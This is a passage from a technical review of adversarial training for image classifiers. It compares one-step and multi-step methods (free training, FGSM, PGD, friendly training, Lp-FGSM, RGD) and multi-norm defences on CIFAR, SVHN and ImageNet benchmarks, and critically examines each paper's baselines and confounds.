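5. Return to step 1 with the same images until the batch has had m turns, and carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Each image goes through m attack steps in a row, but the weights change between them. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total cost close to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, free training with eight replays took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20, for wide networks trained at 8/255:

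| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Free, 2 replays | 91.5% / 33.9% | 69.2% / 15.4% |
| Free, 4 replays | 87.8% / 41.2% | 65.3% / 20.6% |
| Free, 8 replays | 86.0% / 46.8% | 62.1% / 25.9% |
| Free, 10 replays | 83.9% / 46.3% | 59.3% / 25.2% |
| PGD-2 | – | 67.9% / 17.1% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% / 45.8% | 59.9% / 22.8% |

More replays help only up to a point, because they leave fewer separate passes through the training images. On ImageNet at 2/255, four replays gave 43.4% robust accuracy and eight gave 40.0%.

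Free training is also hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' idea that training examples must cover the whole allowed region. The perturbation starts at zero and moves by exactly ε at each step, so every entry is −ε, 0 or ε. The network never trains on values in between, yet it becomes robust.

On ImageNet at 4/255, two-step PGD training produced a more robust network than free training with four replays (36.3% against 31.8%), but took about 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues got nearly the same robustness, 36.0%, by free-training a deeper network, which took about 2.4 times as long as free-training the original one. When computation is limited, it may therefore be better to use it on a larger network than on a second attack step.

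Free training is still used. Teymourian and colleagues include it as a baseline with eight replays, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it to train all its robust models.

### The multi-step baseline was too low

In those experiments, free training matched or beat PGD-7 at about a seventh of the cost. Wong and colleagues later trained a smaller network with all three methods, using faster arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The last column gives the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy in separate, shorter runs:

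| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time | Time to reach 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min | 6 min |
| Free, 8 replays | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 min | 17 min |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min | 17 min |

PGD-7 is now more than 4 points ahead. It also beats Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, even though they used a wider network and tested it against a weaker attack. Their network was trained for about 200 epochs, and the new one for only about 40. One likely reason for the improvement is that the shorter run avoided robust overfitting, in which too much multi-step training makes a network less robust on new images, but gradually, unlike in catastrophic overfitting.

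Wong and colleagues nevertheless describe one-step training as just as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this is true only in comparison with the older PGD result of 45.8%. Their MNIST experiment supports the claim better. They trained two small networks, one with a single step and one with 40-step PGD, and used an exact solver to find their true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The one-step network reached 96.8% and the PGD network 96.7%. This rules out gradient masking as the explanation for the one-step network's accuracy, though MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10.

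### Two, ten and sixteen steps

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the number of steps while keeping the network, a wide ResNet, and the rest of the training fixed. It measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with a strong mixture of attacks, including two from AutoAttack. The last column is for networks that also trained on 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier.

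| Steps | Step size | Greatest movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 87.8% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 10/255 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 14/255 | 86.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 18/255 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 29/255 | 85.9% | 51.3% | 58.9% |

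The second step makes by far the biggest difference. The one-step network probably collapsed during training. Gowal and colleagues kept the most robust checkpoint of each run, and this network's low clean accuracy resembles that of the networks Wong and colleagues rescued by stopping early. If it did collapse, the 14-point jump comes mostly from avoiding collapse.

Going from two steps to ten raises robust accuracy by another 3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3, but it also lets the attack move each value further. For up to four steps, Gowal and colleagues set the step size so that the attack could move each value by 10/255 in total. Beyond four steps, they kept the step size at 0.007, so the total distance grew with the number of steps. With a random start and a total distance of 10/255, three in eight values start too far from the upper limit to reach it, whereas with ten steps every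 value can reach either limit.

Without extra images, doubling the steps from two to four at the same reach added only 0.2 points. Doubling them again to eight and increasing the reach added 2.1 points. Much of the benefit credited to more steps may therefore come from the greater reach, although four steps beat two by 1.6 points with the extra images. Testing two steps of 8/255 or four of 4/255 would help separate the two effects.

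The gain from ten steps to sixteen is 0.5 points, about twice the standard deviation of 0.23 points across ten repeated ten-step runs. Several changes that add little or no computation had larger effects on the ten-step network:

| Change to ten-step training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Raise the training budget to 9.6/255 | 51.8% |
| Average the weights, at the best setting | 52.3% |
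| Lower the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in two drops | 47.5% |

In these comparisons, the learning-rate schedule matters as much as the difference between two steps and ten. Training the same multi-step method with different schedules can easily lead two papers to different conclusions about whether one-step training performs as well.

### Stopping soon after a mistake

More steps can also push an example too far. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, which runs PGD but checks the network's prediction before each step. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the network never misclassifies it, the attack runs for the maximum number of steps. With τ = 0, the attack stops at the first misclassification, much like Kim and colleagues'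 search along a single FGSM step. The method becomes ordinary PGD when τ equals the maximum number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues argue that PGD can push an image well past the decision boundary, into a region where images of another class normally lie, so the network has to fit overlapping classes. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell birds from deer and plotted the outputs of one of its later layers. The two classes overlapped heavily for examples made with PGD-20 but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

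They then varied τ from 0 to 10 on CIFAR-10, with at most ten steps of 0.007 and a budget of 8/255. They trained a small network and a ResNet-18 five times at each setting. Beyond τ = 2, clean accuracy kept falling while robust accuracy levelled off. They recommend values of τ from 0 to 3.

Stopping early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when very few steps are enough to make the network err. The number of steps needed grows as the network becomes more robust, so the attack gets harder without a schedule set by hand. The method also tolerates larger budgets. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with budgets above 0.06 (about 15/255), ordinary PGD training produced much less robustness, even to attacks at 8/255. Friendly training held up better, though with τ = 3 its robustness also declined at budgets above 0.09.

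On a wide network, friendly training at 8/255 reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% under PGD-20. At a training budget of 16/255, the figures were 87.0% and 49.9%. Zhang and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy of 89.3% is still about 6 points below what an ordinary wide network achieves, and their PGD baseline is again the 45.8% reported by Mądry and colleagues, which they quoted instead of retraining the model. The experiment with τ is better evidence because it compares friendly and ordinary PGD training under the same conditions.

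### Strong attacks and weak ones

Mądry and colleagues argue for training against the strongest possible attack because if the loss is low at the worst point in the allowed region, it is low everywhere in the region, and no attack within the budget can succeed. A low loss at some other point does not guarantee this. Gowal and colleagues add that training with fewer than seven steps often leads to gradient masking without special care to prevent it.

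The argument is sound, but it supports a thorough search, which may not need many steps. In Mądry and colleagues' own tests, the loss stopped rising after a small number of PGD steps. Steps beyond that point do not bring training closer to the guarantee.

Wong and colleagues argue that training needs only a rough approximation to the worst case, although testing needs a strong attack. Zhang and colleagues go further and say that training on the worst case can be harmful, particularly early on. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks learned nothing useful from PGD examples, which is consistent with this view.

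A one-step attack is weak because it relies on a single gradient, which may be misleading. A friendly attack recomputes the gradient at every step but is designed to stop once the model misclassifies the image. Friendly training's results therefore support using shorter perturbations for some images, but they don't show that a poor search is good enough.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Most of these comparisons differ in network, schedule or test attack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, tried to remove such differences by rewriting more than twenty training methods in one codebase. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Every method trained for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and without extra images. The scores below are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds:

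| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
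| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 min |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

LIET is a one-step method meant to remove label information from the attack's starting point and from training. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images.

PGD with weight averaging comes first on both CIFAR datasets, while LIET rises from third on CIFAR-10 to second on CIFAR-100 and first on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is 0.11 points, less than the variation between seeds, but it trained in 3.2 hours instead of 7.9. Free training does about as well as plain PGD on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao consider the rankings broadly stable. This holds for many methods, but NuAT drops from second on CIFAR-10 to last on the other two datasets, so testing on CIFAR-10 alone would greatly overrate it.

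The ranking of the methods also depends on the test attack. On CIFAR-10, six one-step methods score higher than averaged PGD under PGD-10, but none does under AutoAttack.

### Weight averaging and PGD's two scores

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. How far this holds depends on whether PGD training uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, PGD scores 3.4 points below the one-step method N-FGSM without weight averaging and 2.7 points above it with weight averaging.

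Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD with and without it. Memory use suggests that only plain PGD was run without averaging. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB, while averaged PGD, FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. The gap is similar on the other two datasets, at 0.08 or 0.09 GB. If the one-step methods did use averaging, they should be compared with averaged PGD, and their apparent advantage over multi-step training mostly disappears.

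Averaging the weights raised PGD's score by 6.2 points, much more than the 1.5 points that Gowal and colleagues found. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the difference. Pan and Yao lowered the rate smoothly, and Gowal and colleagues found that a smooth schedule hurt PGD training when they didn't average the weights.

Pan and Yao also don't state the perturbation budget or the number and size of the PGD steps, which all matter when comparing one-step and multi-step training. In their benchmark, PGD took 3.5 times as long as FGSM, which would fit six or seven steps.

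### Checkpoints that hide a collapse

For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. This is a reasonable way to choose a network to use, but the results don't show what happened later in training. Plain FGSM, which ended at 0% robust accuracy in earlier experiments, reaches 37.28% in the benchmark, with 69.2% clean accuracy. These results are similar to those of the network that Wong and colleagues obtained by early stopping. Weight averaging may also have delayed the collapse in robust accuracy.

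Random-start FGSM averages 43.09% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds. With a spread this large, the average probably combines successful runs with at least one that failed early.

The selection rule sometimes picks a bad checkpoint. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Under AutoAttack it averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those AutoAttack figures would result if two runs scored about 47% and the third about 3%. Yet all three runs must have scored at least 46% under PGD-10, so the rule could not detect the failure.

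### Separating steps from everything else

The strongest one-step methods in the benchmark also change other parts of training. LIET and NuAT change the training loss. FGSM-PGI, which scored 49.89% on CIFAR-10, starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training. Pan and Yao did not add any of these features to a multi-step attack, so LIET's near-tie with averaged PGD could mean that extra steps are unnecessary or that LIET's other features make up for taking only one step. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so a replication by another group would be useful.

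N-FGSM allows a cleaner comparison with PGD because it trains on altered images without an added penalty or saved information, though it still differs in its noise, step size and lack of clipping. Averaged PGD beats it by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, but takes about three and a half times as long to train.

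## Experiments that vary the norm

Nearly all the training runs described so far use L-infinity as both the step norm and the threat norm. A researcher can change the step norm to make different training examples for the same attacker, or change the threat norm to prepare the network for a different attacker.

### One-step training between L2 and L-infinity

Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that catastrophic overfitting is common in L-infinity training and rare in L2 training. In their example, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 collapsed when trained at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but stayed stable at an L2 budget of 32/255. However, the L2 budget is about 0.125, while a sign step of 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, so the stable network trained on perturbations about 14 times shorter.

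Mehouachi and Jabari's method, Lp-FGSM, covers the range between the two norms. It takes one steepest-ascent step of Lp length ε from the clean image. They trained networks for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255 with fixed values of p, then tested them with a 50-step L-infinity PGD attack.

With p of 2 or 4, training was stable, but robust accuracy was only 20% to 40%. With p of 32 or more, the networks were more robust at first and then collapsed. The highest value of p that avoided collapse was below 16 on CIFAR-100, between about 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10, and higher on SVHN.

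Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradient concentration. When a few entries dominate the gradient, most of a sign step has little effect on the loss. They tracked the participation ratio, a measure of how many gradient entries matter, during an FGSM run on CIFAR-10. The ratio fell sharply as the network collapsed, and the angle between the gradient and its sign widened.

The timing alone can't show that concentration causes collapse. Lowering p is a better test because it narrows the angle between the step and the gradient, but at a fixed ε it also shortens the step.

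### Lower p also means a shorter step

For a 32-by-32 colour image, dividing the greatest L2 length of an Lp step by √3,072 gives the greatest typical change per pixel value:

| Step norm | Greatest L2 length | Greatest typical change at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | ε | 0.14/255 |
| L4 | 7.4ε | 1.1/255 |
| L16 | 34ε | 4.8/255 |
| L32 | 43ε | 6.2/255 |
| L-infinity | 55ε | 8/255 |

With p = 2, the network trains on almost unaltered images, so its low robustness at 8/255 is unsurprising. The step's length could also explain where collapse begins. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 works up to a budget of 6/255, and an L32 step changes a typical pixel by about that much. Their network was smaller, so the match may be partly coincidence.

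The SVHN results fit this explanation poorly. In Mehouachi and Jabari's own runs with the random-start recipe, SVHN networks collapsed at 6/255, while CIFAR-10 networks did not collapse until 8/255. If length determined the outcome, SVHN networks should need a lower p than CIFAR-10 networks, but they tolerated a higher one. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 runs used different networks, which weakens the comparison.

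A length-matched experiment would pair each Lp run with a sign-step run whose perturbations have the same average L2 length. The lengths should be measured from the actual perturbations, because the table gives only upper limits. Everything else, including the network, the optimiser and the test attack, would have to stay the same. If the shortened sign steps avoided collapse as well as the Lp steps and gave the same robustness, the direction of the Lp step would not matter.

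Lengthening the Lp step instead, to match the sign step's L2 length, can push entries past the L-infinity limit. In the four-number example from the theory section, the L4 step has an L2 length of 0.14 and the sign step has a length of 0.20. Stretching the L4 step to 0.20 raises its largest entry to 0.128, above the limit of 0.1. The experimenter would have to allow entries above the limit or clip them, and clipping would change the step's direction again.

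### Choosing p for each image

The adaptive version of Lp-FGSM sets p for each image from the participation ratio and entropy gap of its gradient. It uses the largest p that narrows the angle between the step and the gradient by a set fraction, β. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

For a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve, the adaptive method's formula gives a p of about 140 when β is 0.01 and about 16 when β is 0.1. More concentrated gradients usually get a lower p. With β = 0.01, the setting for CIFAR-10, the step is only about 5% shorter than a sign step for a typical bell-curve gradient. In the same set of experiments, plain FGSM collapsed at 8/255 and the adaptive method did not. Such a small reduction in length seems unlikely to explain the difference, which supports the idea that direction matters. A run with sign steps of 7.6/255 would test whether the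 shorter length alone prevents the collapse.

For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs with β = 0.1. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.72% / 38.21% | 48.50% / 25.86% | 48.55% / 0.08% |
| FGSM, random start | 56.29% / 36.86% | 50.81% / 25.12% | 47.67% / 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 54.39% / 38.07% | 47.56% / 26.28% | 47.70% / 17.12% |
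| Adaptive Lp-FGSM | 53.18% / 37.94% | 48.42% / 28.35% | 48.61% / 19.79% |

At 6/255, adaptive Lp-FGSM leads N-FGSM by 2.7 points. Mehouachi and Jabari took the other three rows from de Jorge and colleagues instead of retraining those methods, so differences in training could explain a gap of this size. Step length is also a bigger concern here, because for an image with about 150,000 values and a p of 16, the step is less than half as long as a sign step.

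On CIFAR-10, the size of the lead depends on the test attack. These are robust accuracies for wide networks:

| Training method | 8/255, PGD-50-10 | 8/255, AutoAttack | 16/255, PGD-50-10 | 16/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 49.51% | 41.65% | 25.11% | 22.50% |
| Adaptive Lp-FGSM | 51.31% | 42.43% | 37.16% | 25.89% |

At 16/255, the Lp-trained network leads by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 points under AutoAttack, so PGD misses many of the adversarial examples around that network. At 8/255, the AutoAttack scores are less than a point apart, which is close to the variation between seeds. The method stayed stable for 200 epochs at both budgets.

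Mehouachi and Jabari also entered their method in Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark. On its own, adaptive Lp-FGSM scored 46.77% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.28% for FGSM and 47.77% for N-FGSM. It took 2% longer to train than FGSM.

Their best score, 49.62%, comes from adding a noisy start and a consistency term to plain Lp-FGSM. The consistency term penalises differences between the network's outputs at the noisy image and at the end of the step. To check what the Lp step contributes, they ran the same recipe with sign steps. Two seeds averaged 49.34%, and the third collapsed at epoch 37, when its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16%. Most of the improvement over plain Lp-FGSM therefore comes from the two additions. The Lp step may make the recipe more stable, but the only evidence is one collapse in three runs.

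The steps in this comparison also differ in length. At the benchmark setting of β = 0.04, a gradient with normally distributed entries gives a p of about 37 and a step about a fifth shorter than a sign step. The networks trained on Lp steps had about 3 points more clean accuracy, as is usual with shorter steps. But in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, cutting the step from 8/255 to 6/255 also lowered robust accuracy by nearly 4 points, and the Lp step did not lower it. A fair control would use sign steps of about 6.4/255.

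### Dropping the smallest gradient entries

ZeroGrad sets the smallest gradient entries to zero before taking signs. For the gradient (4, −2, 1, 1), zeroing the two smallest entries gives the step (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0).

An Lp step changes a pixel value less when its gradient entry is smaller. If one entry is a thousand times smaller than another, its pixel value moves about 80% as far at p = 32 and a tenth as far at p = 4.

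In the results that Mehouachi and Jabari list, ZeroGrad works well at moderate budgets and poorly at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reaches 48.32% under PGD-50-10, which is about a point below N-FGSM, but its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher. At 16/255, its robust accuracy is 14.66%, compared with 25.11% for N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy is 75%. On SVHN, it is already almost 10 points behind N-FGSM at 8/255.

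Dropping entries also shortens the step. If ZeroGrad leaves half the pixel values unchanged, the step's L2 length falls by 29%. One would expect training examples that change too little to produce high clean accuracy and weak robustness at large budgets.

### Using the raw gradient

PGD can also use the gradient itself, including the sizes of its entries, instead of its sign, but making only this change weakens an L-infinity attack. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to clipping after every step.

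Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the first raw step raises a pixel value by 20. Clipping reduces the change to 8, just as if the step had been 8. If the next gradient is weaker and lowers the value by 5, the change becomes 3, even though the first step was four times as large as the second.

Their attack, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped running total:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\nabla_x L\bigl(\theta,\,x+\operatorname{clip}(\delta_t),\,y\bigr)$$

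In the example, the total goes from 20 to 15, and the pixel value stays at its limit of 8. The attack clips only the final perturbation and the copy it uses to compute the gradient. It needs no extra passes through the network.

Yang and colleagues compared the attacks on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, after tuning the step size of each. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixel values at the limit after 7 steps |
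|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with signs | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw PGD, clipped at every step | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Raw PGD also leaves many pixel values near their starting point, because their gradient entries are too small to move them. Yang and colleagues explain why this matters by proving, for a small network, that the increase in loss from a step has an upper bound that grows with the size of the change. But a larger change need not raise the loss more, since this is only an upper bound. RGD moves fewer pixel values to the boundary than sign-based PGD and is still slightly stronger.

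In the first column, the 3-point difference between the two raw attacks after one step must come from their step sizes, because both start from the clean image and are otherwise identical until the second step. Sign-based PGD starts from a random point, which also affects its first result.

On four other robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, seven steps of RGD lowered accuracy more than sign-based PGD did, but the difference was less than 0.4 points. The difference was slightly larger at 16/255 and shrank there as the number of steps grew. Using the sizes of the gradient entries, and not only their signs, therefore helps most when an attack has few steps.

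The training results are much more dramatic. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255:

| Network and number of training steps | Trained with sign-based PGD | Trained with RGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 5 steps | 84.41% / 29.32% | 76.35% / 44.67% |
| ResNet, 10 steps | 79.41% / 38.15% | 78.35% / 47.16% |
| Wide ResNet, 5 steps | 89.83% / 37.86% | 86.17% / 52.15% |
| Wide ResNet, 10 steps | 80.53% / 48.33% | 86.04% / 52.19% |

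A 15-point gain is hard to reconcile with an attack that is less than half a point stronger. The sign-based results are probably too low. Wong and colleagues got 50.7% from seven-step PGD training of a ResNet-18, and Gowal and colleagues got 47.8% from two steps with a wide network, both under stronger test attacks. Yang and colleagues did not test their trained networks with AutoAttack, so they also can't rule out gradient masking.

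### Training under one threat norm and testing under another

Changing the threat norm has a much larger effect than changing the step norm. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared optimisers by training the same networks under several threat norms. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with ten-step attacks and stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for adversarial training:

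| Threat norm in training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| L2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| L1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

The last column, union accuracy, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks. Among the networks trained under a single norm, the one trained for a given attack is the most robust to it. L-infinity training also protects fairly well against L2 attacks but gives almost no robustness to L1 attacks.

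This may be because FGSM training implicitly penalizes the L1 norm of the input gradient, which can be small even if a few entries are large. An L1 attack concentrates its budget on those entries. It can move a few pixel values from one extreme to the other, while L-infinity training never changes a pixel value by more than 8 levels.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) found the same weakness in ten L-infinity models from RobustBench. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging, and accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below accuracy under L-infinity. The abstract calls this the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2 points. Talluri used only one L1 attack, EAD, with budgets from 1 to 10. A stronger attack or a larger budget could cause a bigger drop. The corresponding drop in Yan and colleagues' table is 38 points.

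However, robustness learned under L-infinity sometimes transfers to L1. When Yan and colleagues trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, under L-infinity, it kept 32.59% accuracy under L1 attacks and 30.97% under L-infinity attacks. A larger transformer gave similar results, but two wide convolutional networks scored only about 8% under L1. The experiments don't show which difference between the networks is responsible.

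### Why L1 attacks need their own step and projection

A pure L1 step changes only one pixel value. A ten-step attack could then change at most ten values, each by no more than 1, so it could never use a budget of 12. The L1 attack that Yan and colleagues use therefore changes the k values with the largest gradients at each step, with k greater than one.

Projection also differs under L1, where the budget limits the total size of the changes. To find the nearest allowed perturbation, projection reduces every change by the same amount and sets any that would pass zero to zero, so small changes tend to disappear. For changes of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and a budget of 1, the reduction is 0.15, which leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

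Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so if the first pixel value in this example starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1. Clipping it after the projection leaves 0.55 of the budget unused, which the other pixel values could have used. *Mind the box* therefore projects onto the set of images that satisfy both the budget and the pixel range. An attack that leaves the pixel range out of the projection is weaker than its budget allows, so training on it gives less robustness and testing with it makes a network look more robust than it is.

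### Training for several norms at once

The most direct approach is to attack each training image under every norm. The training loss can then be the average or the maximum of the losses under these attacks. With three norms, either version roughly triples the computation needed to make adversarial examples.

Multi steepest descent (MSD) combines the norms within a single attack. At each iteration, it computes the steepest step under every norm, projects each result onto that norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore switch norms between iterations, but it must evaluate several candidates each time.

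Extreme-norm training, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, uses only L1 and L-infinity. A linear classifier, where an attack lowers the margin by its budget times the dual norm of the weights, shows why this can also protect against L2. Let ε₁ be the L1 budget and ε∞ the L-infinity budget. Since

$$\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty,$$

a classifier that withstands both attacks also withstands any L2 attack with a budget up to √(ε₁ε∞). For budgets of 12 and 8/255, this is 0.61, which is above the standard L2 budget of 0.5.

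Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the last row of Yan and colleagues' table is consistent with the argument. They chose either an L1 or an L-infinity attack at random for each batch. The network never trained on L2 examples, yet its L2 accuracy was within a point of that of the network trained only on L2. Compared with L-infinity training, the mixture lowered L-infinity accuracy by 5 points and raised union accuracy from 8% to 40%. In a larger network, the mixture added only 12 minutes to the 51 hours and 47 minutes that L-infinity training took.

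The choice of budgets can change which method looks best. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. One is RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024), which encourages the network to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms. Another combines RAMP with the S2O penalty, which reduces correlations between the network's weights. Jin and colleagues also list a method from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), who studied both the average and the worst-case loss, but they don't name the version. The first three rows use an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5, and the last three use 8/255 and 1.5. The L1 budget is always 12.

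| Training method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme norms, smaller budgets | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, smaller budgets | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| RAMP with S2O, smaller budgets | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Extreme norms, larger budgets | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, larger budgets | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
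| RAMP with S2O, larger budgets | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

In every row, union accuracy is almost the same as accuracy under the hardest attack. At the smaller budgets, that attack is L1, and extreme-norm training is 1 point behind the Tramèr and Boneh method. At the larger budgets, it is L2, and extreme-norm training is 10 points behind. An L2 budget of 1.5 is far above 0.61, so L1 and L-infinity training would not cover it even in the linear case. RAMP has most of the best results in the table. Without S2O, its union accuracy is 59.1% at the smaller budgets and 37.1% at the larger ones.

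*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of the network on L-infinity attacks and another on L2 attacks, so that one set of weights doesn't have to handle both norms throughout training. It mixes the two sets of weights into a running average and, from a chosen point in training, periodically restarts both copies from that average.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep some of the specialised weights in the finished network. They train one network for L1 and one for L-infinity, find a path of good networks between them, and take weights from several points on the path. The final network has several versions of a few of its layers, called experts, and a router picks one version for each input. The baselines are MSD and ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from such a path:

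| Dataset and training method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72% | 17.63% | 33.16% | 24.85% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65% | 18.32% | 35.90% | 17.42% | 15.86% |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 19.71% | 36.48% | 28.40% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90% | 38.20% | 49.80% | 62.10% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22% | 40.46% | 50.68% | 42.18% | 37.52% |
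| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 41.96% | 54.34% | 67.62% | 39.65% |

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets are 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-100, and 4/255, 2 and 75 for ImageNet-100. The new method leads in every column under AutoAttack.

However, a router gives an attacker a second target. Zhang and Wang also built an L-infinity attack that steers inputs towards the expert specialised for L1 and then makes that expert fail. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14.58%. If it used the same budget of 8/255, the true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is below both baselines' scores. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the attack was 38.18%, so a small lead could remain.

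To limit this weakness, Zhang and Wang exclude experts that are much less robust under their worst norm than the best network on the path. Relaxing that rule on ImageNet-100 raised L-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.96% to 47.53%, but lowered accuracy under the attack on the router from 38.18% to 15.67%.

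## Experiments that vary the loss the attack climbs

Most of the training runs so far used cross-entropy both to make the altered images and to update the weights. An attack can instead maximize the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, or the change in the network's output.

All of these losses depend on the altered image only through the logits, z. By the chain rule, the input gradient is then a sum over the classes:

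$$\nabla_x L=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i$$

At a given image, the network determines the gradients of the logits, so attacks that climb different losses differ only in the coefficients they put on those gradients. A positive coefficient pushes that class's score up, and a negative one pushes it down.

### Four losses and the directions they push

Let y be the correct class and pᵢ the probability the network gives class i. The cross-entropy and its coefficients are

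$$\text{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\ \ (i\neq y)$$

An attack on cross-entropy lowers the correct score and raises every wrong score in proportion to its probability.

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner popularised, compares only two scores:

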